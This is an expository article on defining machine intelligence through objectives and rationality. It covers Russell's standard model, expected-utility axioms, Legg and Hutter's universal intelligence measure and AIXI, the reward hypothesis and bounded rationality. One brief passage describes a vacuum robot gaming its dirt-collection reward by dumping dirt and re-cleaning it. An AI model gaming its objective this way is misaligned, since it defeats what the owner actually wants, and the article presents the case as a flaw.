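# Defining machine intelligence by objectives and rationality: the standard model, its limits and its critics

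## The standard model: intelligence as acting to achieve objectives

Artificial intelligence researchers usually define a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. How it reasons and whether it resembles a human mind do not matter. The best-known wording of this definition comes from *Human Compatible* (2019) by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell also gave the name "the standard model" to the way engineers apply the idea, which is to write down a fixed objective, put it into a machine and let the machine optimise.

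The idea is far older than computers. Philosophers and mathematicians developed it as an account of how people, especially gamblers, should make choices, and AI researchers adopted it along with its mathematics. One objection is that no real machine has the computing power that the purest form of the definition requires. Some researchers would rather measure intelligence by how well an agent learns than by how well it performs, and some philosophers doubt that anything very intelligent could fail to question its own goals. Russell finds the definition reasonable for people but thinks it is a mistake to build machines to fit it.

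### Agents, policies and expected utility

An agent is anything that perceives and acts on its surroundings, which are called its environment. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the textbook Russell wrote with Peter Norvig, introduces both terms with a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. The cleaner perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. It can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing.

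A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does after each possible history of perceptions and actions. One short policy for the cleaner is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. One could also write the policy as a table with a row for every possible history, though the table would be infinite unless the histories had a maximum length. The table describes only the cleaner's behavior, and many different programs could produce the same table. The textbook distinguishes the policy, which is a mathematical object, from the program that runs.

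How good a policy is depends on the objective, the standard by which an agent's actions are judged. Suppose the cleaner earns one point for each clean square at each moment, over 1,000 moments, and that clean squares stay clean. The short policy then does as well as any other could. If the cleaner also loses a point for every move, the same policy on the same machine becomes a poor one, because the cleaner keeps moving between two clean squares until time runs out.

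An objective can be a goal to reach, a cost to minimize or a reward to maximize. The most general form is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Agents seldom know for certain what their actions will lead to, so the standard way to compare actions is by expected utility, the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

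Suppose a hospital robot has to carry a blood sample to the laboratory and can take either of two corridors. The short corridor is clear 80% of the time, which allows a prompt delivery with a utility of 100. The other 20% of the time a trolley blocks the way and the robot has to double back, which reduces the utility to 20. The long corridor is always clear and has a utility of 80. The short corridor's expected utility is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84, so the robot should take it. A change in either the facts or the objective could reverse that choice. The long corridor would be better if the chance of a trolley rose above 25%. It would also be better if the facts stayed the same but the hospital considered late deliveries more harmful and gave the detour a utility of −200, since the short corridor's expected utility would then be only 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40.

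A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility given the available information, with no allowance for the time and computation that deciding takes. If the robot takes the short corridor at 80% and meets a trolley, it has still chosen correctly, because it acted on the information it had. *Intelligent Agents* gives the example of a man who crosses an empty Champs-Élysées to greet a friend and is crushed by a cargo door that falls off an airliner. His decision to cross was perfectly rational despite the outcome. Ignorance does not always make a choice rational, though. Someone who steps into a busy road without looking has no information about the oncoming truck, but looking was an available action and would have raised the expected utility.

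### From Aristotle to the axioms

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces this way of thinking to a line in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*: "We deliberate not about ends, but about means." A doctor takes healing as a settled end, and an orator takes persuasion. Each works backwards from the end, asking what would bring it about, until he reaches something he can do now. If a step is impossible, such as getting money he cannot get, he gives up the plan. Aristotle says more about ends elsewhere, but the later theory draws only on this part. Reasoning of this kind is now called instrumental rationality, which is skill at choosing means to whatever ends one has, without judging the ends.

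The passage does not account for chance. "Buy a lottery ticket, win a million dollars, buy the house" is a chain of means leading to an end, but it is not a sensible plan. In 1662 the French theologian Antoine Arnauld drew on the study of gambling to propose that people should maximise the expected value of the outcome. Under this rule, a 20% chance of $10 is worth $2 and a 5% chance of $100 is worth $5, so the second bet is better. A gambler who faced the same pair of bets over and over would end up richer by following the rule.

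Ranking gambles by expected monetary value goes wrong for large sums. Under this rule, a 1% chance of $1,000,000,100 is worth one dollar more than a certain $10,000,000, and hardly anyone would agree. In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli suggested that people weigh outcomes by their usefulness, or utility, rather than by the money, and that each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. Russell once asked his graduate students what odds of winning a billion dollars would tempt them to give up a certain ten million. They answered about 50%. If getting nothing has zero utility, the students valued a hundred times the money at roughly twice the utility.

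Bernoulli's utility cannot be observed directly. Observers can see what people choose, but choices between guaranteed outcomes reveal only the order of people's preferences, not how much more they prefer one outcome to another. In 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey showed that choices between gambles do reveal this. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version in 1944, in a book with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They began with four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is any option that yields various outcomes with known probabilities.

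- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks B between A and C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: mixing A and B, in the same proportion, with any third lottery does not alter which of the two the agent prefers.

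The theorem is that an agent satisfies all four if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ.

The proof constructs the utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Amsterdam, the worst outcome, has a utility of 0, and Cardiff, the best, has a utility of 1. By continuity, there is a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam that the traveller likes as much as Bangkok. If that lottery gives a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of ¾, or 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Independence then lets us replace every outcome in a complicated lottery with its matching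 gamble between the best and the worst. This reduces each lottery to a single overall chance of getting the best outcome, which is its expected utility. The agent prefers the lottery with the larger chance.

The expected utility theorem does not specify what anyone should want, and an agent can satisfy its axioms without calculating anything. For example, a person rightly blinks when a finger comes near their eye, without multiplying probabilities by utilities. Russell calls maximising expected utility a "purely external description" of a rational agent.

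The axioms are also disputed. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone who finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C, would willingly swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a small sum to get A back, ending up where they began with less money. Completeness is harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, and reports that many theorists think rationality does not require an agent to be able to make such comparisons. Experiments also show that people systematically violate the axioms. The theorem is best read as a statement of what consistency under uncertainty means, given fairly demanding assumptions. Engineers found it useful because, unlike economists, they could try to build something that met this standard.

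### Why researchers chose rational action over imitating people

Artificial intelligence began with human behaviour as its standard, rather than the achievement of objectives. The National Academy of Sciences' *John McCarthy* (2024) records that the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer workshop, which gave the field its name, set the problem as getting a machine to do things that people would call intelligent if a human did them. John McCarthy, a young mathematician, took the lead in writing the proposal. A good deal of early work used a similar standard. Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 that a machine should pass his test if a questioner could not tell its written answers from a person's. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon went further and wanted the steps of their General Problem Solver, a program of around 1960, to match the order and timing of the steps that people took on the same problems.

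Other researchers instead judged machines by a standard of correctness. One tradition applied that standard to thought and tried to build intelligent machines using formal logic. But ordinary logic needs premises known with certainty, which are rarely available, and correct reasoning does not by itself produce action. Sometimes a reflex works better than reasoning, as when a person pulls a hand off a hot stove. The alternative was to apply the standard to action and treat inference as one of several means of acting rationally.

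McCarthy also came to define intelligence in terms of goals. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy 2007) defines it as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." He thought Turing's test was one-sided. A machine that passed it would certainly be intelligent, but a machine could be intelligent without knowing enough about people to imitate one, and some people were easily fooled by rather stupid programs. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he objected to the word "imitate" when the interviewer spoke of using computers to imitate intelligence. He said that intelligence was the ability to do certain things, whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism did them.

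Russell and Norvig compare the choice to the history of flight. Inventors succeeded once they stopped copying birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics, and aeronautical engineering does not aim to build machines that pass for birds. The analogy slightly favours their position, because aerodynamics explained lift without reference to birds, whereas McCarthy admitted that AI still had no solid definition of intelligence that didn't refer to human intelligence. Their stronger argument is that rational action can be defined mathematically, so a designer can work back from the definition to a program and sometimes prove that the program meets it. Nobody can do that when the standard is whatever a person would have done. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, also points out that much of what people do is an accident of evolution that there is no reason to copy.

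The standard model was narrow at first. For decades, the objective was a logical goal, such as being at a certain place, and an intelligent agent was one that found a plan guaranteed to reach it. Researchers added probabilities and trade-offs in the 1980s. By then, the view of intelligence as acting to achieve objectives had become dominant, and it remains so in teaching. For example, Helmert's (2026) *Rational Agents*, a set of lectures at the University of Basel, introduces AI systems as agents that act rationally in an environment.

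### The definition and the practice

Russell calls machines "intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives", and he defines human intelligence in the same words, with "our" in place of "their". He also claims that the field has defined machine intelligence this way from the very beginning, which is too strong, given the Dartmouth proposal. Three years later, he wrote more carefully that some early research aimed at emulating human cognition but that the notion of rationality prevailed.

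The definition of intelligence as acting to achieve objectives tends to get confused with the practice of writing down a fixed objective and building a machine to optimise it. The definition leaves open where the objectives came from. The practice follows from it only with a further premise, which Russell supplies, that machines, unlike people, have no objectives of their own, so people have to give them some. One can accept either the definition or the practice without the other. An engineer can build an insulin pump around a fixed cost function and have no opinion about intelligence. Russell's position is roughly that the definition is right but that fixed objectives are a bad thing to put into machines. In what follows, "the standard model" means the practice.

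Fields other than AI also follow this practice. In each one below, someone states what counts as good or bad, and a procedure then looks for whatever scores best.

| Field | What people supply | What the procedure looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Route-finding | A destination and a cost for each stretch of road | The cheapest sequence of roads that ends there |
| Reinforcement learning | A reward at each step and a discount factor | The policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards |
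| Control theory | A cost for departing from the desired behaviour | The control signals that keep the cost lowest |
| Statistics | A loss for each kind of prediction error | The prediction rule with the lowest expected loss |

All four are versions of one principle. The agent chooses the action a that maximises the sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes, where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. Minimising a cost or a loss is the same as maximising its negative. In route-finding with known roads, every probability is 0 or 1, so only one term of the sum remains. In statistics, the "action" is the choice of a prediction rule. Economists and specialists in operations research, the mathematics of logistics and scheduling, use the same principle.

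In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called a reward at each step and is trained or designed to make the total large. The discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so that a reward arriving after t steps is multiplied by γ^t. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 2 five steps away counts for about 1.18, which is more than a reward of 1 now, but if γ is 0.8 it counts for only about 0.66. Adding up discounted rewards is a special case of utility, and it follows from an extra assumption called stationarity. Stationarity means that if two futures begin with the same event, an agent that prefers one of them still prefers it after the event has happened. Russell notes that a rational agent need not satisfy this assumption, and that it rules out preferences that change with time.

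A simple example from statistics shows how much depends on the objective people supply. Suppose the last three waits for a bus were 1, 2 and 9 minutes, and someone wants a single number as a forecast. The best forecast for these data is the mean, 4 minutes, if the loss is the square of the error, and the median, 2 minutes, if the loss is the size of the error. Each forecast is right for its objective, so neither is more intelligent than the other, and the choice of objective can't be derived from the data.

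### The case for the definition, and its gaps

One merit of Russell's definition is that it applies equally to people, programs, companies and bacteria. The bacterium *E. coli* swims for longer when it senses glucose increasing and tumbles more when it senses glucose decreasing, so its actions tend to get it what it needs, given what it has perceived. By this definition it has a little intelligence, but not much. In a dish where every trail of glucose led to a poison, it would follow the trails to its death without learning to avoid them. The definition therefore allows for degrees of intelligence, whereas a test like Turing's gives a pass or a fail. It also allows very different things to be compared by what they achieve, whether they work by reflex, lookup table or long deliberation.

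The definition also explains why other abilities associated with intelligence, such as perception, memory, learning and planning, matter. Agents that have them tend to do better. The textbook's example of an agent that lacks enough of them is the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to her burrow, leaves it outside while she checks the interior, and then pulls it in. If someone moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks again, and will do so dozens of times. On this definition, the wasp falls short because her actions stop achieving anything once the world departs from the conditions she evolved to handle. Because the definition poses an optimisation problem, three centuries of work on probability, utility and control apply to it directly, which gave it more ready-made mathematics than any rival account of intelligence.

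A definition this broad has drawbacks. *Intelligent Agents* concedes that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that responds to "2 + 2 =" by displaying 4, but that this would explain nothing. The textbook treats the notion of an agent as a tool for analysis, not a way to sort the world into agents and everything else. Read literally, Russell's wording also credits an agent with intelligence for traits unrelated to intelligence. If two robots run the same program and one has a stronger arm, the stronger robot can be expected to achieve more, and so would count as more intelligent. McCarthy's phrase "the computational part" deals with that case, though the computational part is not always so easy to separate from the rest.

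The definition also doesn't specify how many environments count. A chess program achieves its objective very well on a chessboard and nowhere else. Russell observes that a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan at all, while a chess program plans very well but cannot remember, and he concludes that a single scale of intelligence doesn't apply to machines. But the definition's phrase "to the extent that" sounds like a scale. To build one, someone has to decide which environments to test an agent in and how much weight to give each, and different weights will rank the same agents differently.

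The definition also doesn't specify how much computation an agent may use to choose an action. Finding the action with the highest expected utility is infeasible even in chess, so no machine is perfectly rational in any environment of real interest. McCarthy thought the amount of computation mattered a good deal. He complained that chess programs substituted "large amounts of computation for understanding", and took this as a sign that programmers did not yet understand the mechanisms involved. If intelligence is defined purely by external behaviour, it is hard to see a basis for his complaint, since the programs won.

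The word "their" in Russell's definition refers to the machine's objectives, which may differ from what its owner wants. If the designer of the textbook's vacuum cleaner rewards it for the amount of dirt it picks up, it can do very well by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. This achieves the machine's objective but is useless to the owner. Russell's later proposals are based on replacing the machine's objective with what the owner wants.

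We can look up the objective that the designer wrote for the vacuum cleaner, but nobody wrote one for *E. coli*. Russell assumes that its objective is to obtain glucose. Someone else might suppose that its objective is to follow glucose trails, in which case a bacterium that follows one into poison has succeeded. The definition gives no way to choose between these objectives, because it takes the objective as given. If observers are free to infer the objective from the behaviour, almost anything can count as intelligent, even a stone, since they could say its objective is to stay where it is.

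## Measuring intelligence across all environments: Legg and Hutter

Russell's definition doesn't specify which environments to judge an agent in or how to weight them, and it takes the agent's objective as given. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a formula that fills these gaps. It scores an agent by its expected reward across all environments that a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones. The formula grew out of Hutter's earlier theory of an ideal agent, AIXI.

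### Ten definitions and one sentence

Legg and Hutter started from psychologists' definitions of human intelligence. W. F. Dearborn called it the capacity to learn or to profit by experience. David Wechsler, who designed widely used IQ tests, said it involved acting purposefully, thinking rationally and dealing effectively with the environment. Robert Sternberg described it as skill at achieving whatever one wants in life, such as good grades or a career in basketball. In definitions like these, a person interacts with an environment and does well or badly there, which implies a goal. The definitions also stress learning and adapting, which would be pointless if the person already knew everything about the environment. Legg and Hutter condensed these ideas into one sentence, which defines intelligence as how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

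They had picked ten definitions that took a similar view, so the agreement among the definitions is less impressive than it looks. A statement signed by 52 experts, for instance, described intelligence as a mental capability that involves reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning, without mentioning goals. Like Russell and Norvig, Legg and Hutter treat such abilities as means to goals, so a machine can also count as intelligent through abilities that people lack.

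### Building the formula

In the formal version, the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Rewards convey the goal, as they do in animal training, because a trainer can't explain a task to a dog or an arbitrary machine but can reward the right behaviour. This makes the goal part of the environment, so chess with a reward for winning is a different environment from chess with a reward for losing.

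The value V(π, μ) of a policy π in an environment μ is the total reward that an agent following π can expect there. This total could be infinite if the interaction never ends, so later rewards are usually reduced by a discount factor. But any fixed factor limits how far ahead the agent effectively plans. A factor of 0.95 limits it to about 20 steps, which is too few for some tasks. Legg and Hutter instead consider only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1.

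One of Legg and Hutter's example environments has two actions, up and down, and in round k it gives a reward of 2^−k if the agent's latest action differs from the one before. An agent that always alternates receives every reward, and an agent that acts at random receives half the total on average. A simple learner that only averages the rewards following each action will not discover the pattern, because neither action is better on average, but a learner that also keeps track of its previous action will discover it.

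Legg and Hutter next combine the values from all environments into one score. They can't use a plain average, because there are infinitely many environments and an equal weight for each would be zero. Instead, they give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an IQ test. If intelligent agents favor simple explanations, then doing so should raise an agent's score on average in a measure of intelligence.

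Legg and Hutter measure simplicity using Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K of a string of symbols is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long sequence of coin tosses can almost never be printed by a program much shorter than itself. The complexity K(μ) of an environment μ is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Complexity is different from difficulty. An environment full of intricate patterns is complex, but it is easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

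Each extra bit in the shortest program halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2^−K(μ). The universal intelligence of a policy, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the weighted sum of its values over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 2 and 5 bits, and so weights of 1/4 and 1/32. Agent A has a value of 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one. Agent B has values of 0.5 and 1.0, respectively.

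| | Simple environment (weight 1/4) | Complex environment (weight 1/32) | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.225 + 0.003 ≈ 0.228 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.125 + 0.031 ≈ 0.156 |

A scores higher, even though B has the higher unweighted average. For the same reason, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score. It excels in one fairly complex environment but fails to exploit even trivial regularities elsewhere, so the simple reward-averaging learner outscores it. That seems right for a measure of general intelligence. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they wonder whether a person would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms.

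### AIXI, the agent at the top of the scale

AIXI is the policy with the highest possible Υ. It begins by giving every computable environment the probability 2^−K(μ). After each observation, it rules out environments in which that observation was impossible and lowers the probability of those in which it was unlikely. It then considers every possible future in each remaining environment and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is perfect rationality plus a fixed rule for what to believe before seeing any evidence.

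Nobody can build AIXI or compute an agent's exact Υ. Finding K(μ) means finding the shortest program for μ, and confirming that it is the shortest would require running every shorter program to see what it produces. Some of those programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell them from programs that are merely slow. Even if every K(μ) were known, AIXI's calculation over all possible futures would take impractically long.

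Legg and Hutter don't regard this as a flaw. They compare their definition to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which no finite set of tests can fully check, and argue for improving the tests rather than changing the definition. They also leave efficiency out of the definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they write, we would not call it more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. An enormous lookup table of precomputed answers would count as highly intelligent if it performed well. Leike and Hutter (2015) pointed out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that such a table can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's actions for enough initial steps, if later rewards carry little weight. Russell's alternative, bounded optimality, is instead defined by the best program for a given machine.

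### Dependence on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so K must be defined relative to a reference machine, a particular universal computer that runs the programs. In the two-environment example, suppose the complexities are swapped on another reference machine, so that the environment where B excels takes 2 bits and the other takes 5. A's score falls to 0.9/32 + 0.1/4 ≈ 0.053 and B's rises to 0.5/32 + 1.0/4 ≈ 0.266. B is now more intelligent than A by this measure, although neither agent has changed.

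The choice of machine matters more for Υ than it does for many other purposes. Any universal computer can imitate any other if it first reads a translation program, so switching machines changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. But a ten-bit difference in complexity changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. In sequence prediction, evidence gradually corrects bad starting weights, whereas Υ is a weighted sum with no such correction.

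Leike and Hutter showed how bad this can get. For any policy that a computer can carry out, such as doing nothing, there is an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. On some reference machine, this environment has a very short program and therefore a very large weight. An AIXI built on that machine starts out nearly certain that any departure will end all reward. While it follows the policy, its observations fit the punishing environment exactly as well as the normal one, so it never learns that departing would be safe. It departs only if it expects almost no reward from continuing. In a task that rewards correct guesses of the next binary digit, such an agent can get stuck on a policy that is right a third of the time, when tossing a coin would be right half the time.

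An AIXI built on a badly chosen reference machine can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses an ordinary one. Also, for any computable policy, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives a score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

Leike and Hutter also proved that, for any two policies that differ in a way that affects their rewards, some computable environment rewards the first and punishes the second. Neither policy can therefore do at least as well as the other in every environment. A ranking on that basis would have held on any machine, just as an agent with values of 0.9 and 1.0 in the example would beat both A and B whatever the weights. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Hutter had helped to undermine his own earlier claims, since the 2007 paper had cited strong proofs of AIXI's optimality.

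Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that changing the machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. This reply requires some account of which machines are simple or natural. The mathematician Markus Müller tried to provide one by looking at how long a program each machine needs to imitate the others, but the calculation has no stable solution. Another option is to require short translations to and from a trusted machine, but that leaves open which machine to trust. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers the partial answer that if some class of machines is especially suitable for learning from data, it cannot be a class that permits arbitrary weights.

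Another reply is to change the agent. AIXI gets stuck because it explores too little, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding a good exploration method alleviates the problem. One such method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts for a while as if it were true. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an agent, AIQI, with exploration built in. AIQI predicts directly from its history how much reward will follow each action, without modelling its environment or planning ahead. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward, except that with a set probability it acts at random. An agent that never acts at random, such as AIXI, cannot be sure of ending up close to the best possible performance in every environment. But Leike and Hutter observe that an agent guaranteed to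 learn in every environment must sometimes try actions that it has good reason to think disastrous. Changing the agent also leaves the measure's weights dependent on the choice of machine.

A more basic objection is to Occam's razor itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects simplicity as grounds for the weights. Yet without unequal weights there would be no differences in intelligence to measure, because the "no free lunch" theorems imply that all methods do equally well when averaged uniformly over every possible problem. Legg and Hutter avoid this result only because their weights are unequal. Choosing weights therefore means taking a view about which environments matter, and it seems better to defend that view openly than to look for a machine that removes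 the need for one.

### Estimating the score

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the definition into a test that a computer can run. They generated environments by writing random programs in BF, a minimal programming language with eight commands. Each additional random bit makes a particular program half as likely, so the sampling itself applies the definition's weighting toward short programs. They discarded programs that computed for too long, including those that would never stop. A random bit at the start of each program determined whether to reverse the sign of the rewards, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

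They ran most of their agents on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 rounds in each environment, the agents ranked as they had expected. From lowest to highest, the ranking was random behaviour, a learner that only averages the reward for each action, three versions of a standard reinforcement learning method called Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to AIXI. MC-AIXI did less well in shorter trials because its more elaborate model of the world took longer to learn.

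Legg and Veness also suggested choosing a reference machine that resembles the real world, with three-dimensional space and some elementary physics, so that common challenges get large weights. Their results held up when they enlarged the memory cells' range of symbols or rearranged the outputs, but these are small changes to a single language, and they acknowledged having only one data point. The test also gives considerable weight to trivial environments, since almost 40% of the generated programs had ten symbols or fewer. Such scores need careful interpretation, because people did no better than a simple version of Q-learning on a related test that used small environments with random transitions. Legg and Veness attributed this to the lack of realistic patterns in those environments. That is plausible, but many of the longer programs in their own test also looked incomprehensible to them.

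The measure is now mainly a theoretical yardstick. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it to describe a continuous scale from human-level AI to superintelligence, with AIXI at the far end. In principle, more computation and data raise an agent's score, but for brute-force approximations, the computation needed for each equal step up the scale grows very rapidly.

### Can every goal be written as a reward?

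Universal intelligence treats achieving a goal as collecting reward. This assumes the reward hypothesis, which the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if McCarthy was right that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and every goal is a reward to maximise, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

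Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found goals that the usual kind of reward cannot express. A Markov reward depends only on the current situation and action. Suppose a robot has to paint two rooms, each red or blue, and the owner wants them to be different colours but doesn't mind which is which. The designer can choose four rewards, one for each colour in each room. Both mismatched schemes must earn more than either matching scheme. But the totals for the two mismatched schemes add up to the sum of all four rewards, and so do the totals for the two matching schemes, so this is impossible. A similar problem arises with the goal "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the robot perceives only its position. If left and up are both optimal first moves and both remain optimal later, then a zigzag is also optimal.

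Such goals are common. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and under nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward function. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. Finally, they showed that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments even when no single function works in all of them, which matters for any measure that covers many environments.

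The painting problem disappears if the robot remembers the first room's colour and the reward can depend on it. Legg and Hutter's framework allows this because a reward may depend on the entire history. Their environment that rewards alternating actions is an example. The limits of Markov reward are therefore a problem for much practical reinforcement learning, but not for Υ.

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals can be expressed as rewards. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories and over lotteries among histories. If the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, a utility function exists, and the reward for each step can be the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. For a Markov reward, one more axiom is necessary and sufficient. Under this axiom, putting the same event before two futures may shrink the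 difference in their utility, by a discount factor that can vary with the event, but must not reverse their order. The painting goal violates this axiom, because a red first room makes blue better for the second room and a blue first room makes red better. The proof has been formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

A goal with a hard limit can seem reasonable and still violate the axioms. Suppose a taxi company wants as many trips as possible, subject to at most a 1% chance of an accident. Plan A gives 20 trips and no risk. Plan B gives 30 trips but exceeds the limit with a 1.5% risk, so the company prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the taxis go out at all. A becomes 10 expected trips with no risk, and B becomes 15 expected trips with a 0.75% risk, which is allowed, so the company prefers B. This reversal violates the independence axiom. No reward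 function can express the company's goal, although one could express a similar goal that replaced the limit with a fixed penalty for each accident. Bowling and colleagues classify such goals as falling outside their conditions. The older dispute about the axioms raises the same question of whether the fault lies in the goals or in the conditions.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly notes that accepting the hypothesis means giving up goals whose values cannot be compared or measured on one scale. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that animals have several drives at once, such as hunger and thirst, each with its own set point. The paper concedes that a fixed formula can combine several drives into one number, but a difficulty arises when a drive is a minimum to be met rather than a quantity to be increased.

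Even for a goal that fits the axioms, *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) asks what a reward of 7 means and how to compare it with a reward given to an agent that has a different goal. The utility theorem doesn't settle this, because it leaves the unit of utility open. Yet Υ adds up rewards from environments with different goals. The cap of 1 on total reward makes the sum possible, but only by stipulation. An environment whose rewards can never total more than 0.01 counts for at most a hundredth as much as an equally complex one whose rewards total 1.

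Researchers can also drop reward and keep the rest of the theory. Legg and Hutter admitted that a reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, and that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system to interpret that state. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to a broad class of utility functions over histories, which need not be sums of rewards.

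### Counting optimisation in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) that uses neither rewards nor an average over environments. It starts with the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's preferences, as the one the agent achieved. The agent's optimisation power, in bits, is the number of times one would have to halve the full set of outcomes to get down to that share. If a dispatcher could arrange a day's deliveries in 1,024 ways and only four, counting the one chosen, are at least that good, the share is 1/256 and the optimisation power is 8 bits. If the share is one in a million, the optimisation power is about 20 bits.

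The measure uses only the order of preferences, so it avoids the problem of comparing units of reward. But it still needs a way to count or weight the possible outcomes, and different choices give different answers, much as different reference machines do. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of several such proposals, builds this choice into its setup as a default distribution, which is what one would expect if the agent did nothing or took some standard action.

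A single good outcome may also be due to luck, since one random choice in 256 would match the dispatcher's result. Yudkowsky suggested that someone with a utility function who knows a plan's likely consequences could rate its expected utility against that of all possible plans. One reader of the essay asked how the measure distinguishes intelligence from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely things. Another complained that it ignores how many attempts the agent needed. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so the number of bits in one domain is only one ingredient, and efficiency and breadth still need their own measures.

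The essay also answers the objection that a stone could count as intelligent because its objective is to stay where it is. Describing something as pursuing a goal should improve our predictions. Specifying the goal and how effectively the thing pursues it takes information, and the description must save more information than that when we predict what happens. If a coin always lands heads, adding that it wants to land heads doesn't improve our predictions. The description is useful for a strong chess player because we can predict that the player will win, even though we often can't predict the next move. By this test the stone has no objective, because "it stays where it is" already describes everything it will do.

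## Intelligence when computation is limited

Perfect rationality and AIXI ignore the time and computation it takes to choose an action, so no real agent can meet either standard. Describing every real agent as falling short of the ideal is little help to an engineer who has to choose between designs. The alternative is to include the limits in the standard and judge an agent by how well it does with the computation it has.

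### The cost of thinking

Herbert Simon, who helped write the General Problem Solver, was also an economist. In 1955 he objected to other economists' assumption that people know all their options, foresee the consequences and can work out which is best. He wanted a theory of choice that fitted the information and computing capacity that people and other organisms actually have, and he later called this bounded rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts his point that calculating the best move in chess exactly would require evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. There is little reason to expect everyday problems to be easier to solve exactly.

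Simon's alternative was satisficing, which means considering options until one meets a preset threshold, called the aspiration level. Someone selling a house might decide to accept the first offer of at least $300,000. If successive buyers would offer $280,000, $310,000 and $340,000, the seller accepts the second offer and never receives the third. This takes very little computation, but the result depends on the threshold, and satisficing alone doesn't determine where to set it.

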